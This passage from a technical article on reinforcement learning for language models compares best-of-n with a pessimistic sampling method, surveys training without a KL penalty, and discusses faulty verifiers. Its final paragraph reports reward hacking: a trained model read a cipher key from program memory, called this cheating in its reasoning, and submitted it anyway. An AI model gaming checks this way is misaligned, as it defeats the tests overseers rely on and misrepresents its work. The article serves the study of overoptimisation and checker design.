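choosing the threshold t so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts. For a fixed τ, more samples make the approximation better without making the policy more extreme. The proven lower limit on gold reward therefore holds however large N becomes, whereas best-of-n can keep getting worse. The catch is that the best τ depends on the proxy's error and on how well the reference policy covers good answers, and a developer may know neither.

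The team tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and 8,192 samples per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the reference policy, first for best-of-n and then for the pessimistic method.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
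| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons. The reported errors are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two, so many of the differences could be noise. The comparison also favours the new method, because the team chose the best τ for it but did not tune n for best-of-n. A well-chosen smaller n might have closed much of the gap, particularly for OASST, where accuracy on GSM8K first rose and then fell as n increased.

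### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes don't control K at all. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes a move from adaptive controllers to a small fixed τ and then, in much of the work on reasoning and tool use, to no KL term. The widely used TRL library no longer includes its adaptive controller. The change is most common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Lambert attributes this to such rewards being much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. If the checker were perfect, proxy and gold reward would be equal, so there would be no peak in gold reward to stop at.

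*GLM-5* (2026) removes the KL term from its reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the term available but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. *Tmax* also sets τ to zero, and its training raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Lambert, who worked on the project, says a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

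These recipes instead restrict the drift between the probabilities a token receives during generation and during training. The two can differ slightly because generation and training use different software, and the policy may also change before a long agent run finishes. *GLM-5* ignores tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, and *Tmax* ignores tokens for which an estimate of the difference exceeds 0.1. These limits keep each update reliable, but K can still grow without bound over thousands of updates.

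Dropping the penalty also leaves the objective without a unique optimum. With rewards of 1 and 0, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum, whether it uses many solution methods or just one. A tiny positive τ would select the policy among these that is closest to the reference. Without it, the training process determines which one is reached. Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find policies with a low KL from the starting model, which may be why training without a penalty often works.

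Training without a KL penalty doesn't always work. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the KL term easily led to collapse, which a τ of 0.0001 prevented. At a KL of 100 nats, that penalty subtracts only 0.01 from the reward. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, found that without a penalty the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. It instead used a τ of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. With this schedule, accuracy kept improving well past the point where the unpenalised run had levelled off. In both projects the penalty stabilised training or kept the policy exploring, rather than limiting the damage done by a faulty reward.

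Checkers can be faulty too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty guarantees a low rate of exploits only when the KL budget K and the reference policy's own exploit rate are both small. This guarantee weakens quickly. If the reference policy exploits the checker once in 1,000 responses, a budget of 2 nats allows that rate to rise to 39%.

The *Tmax* team worked on the checkers instead. A language-model judge rated 76% of the original tasks as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tasks and dropping those the team couldn't repair raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 59.8% to 65.6%. A light check of the final model still found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but read the key from the program's memory. In its reasoning, it described this as cheating, but it submitted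 the answer anyway. The benchmark's tests gave both attempts a score of zero.
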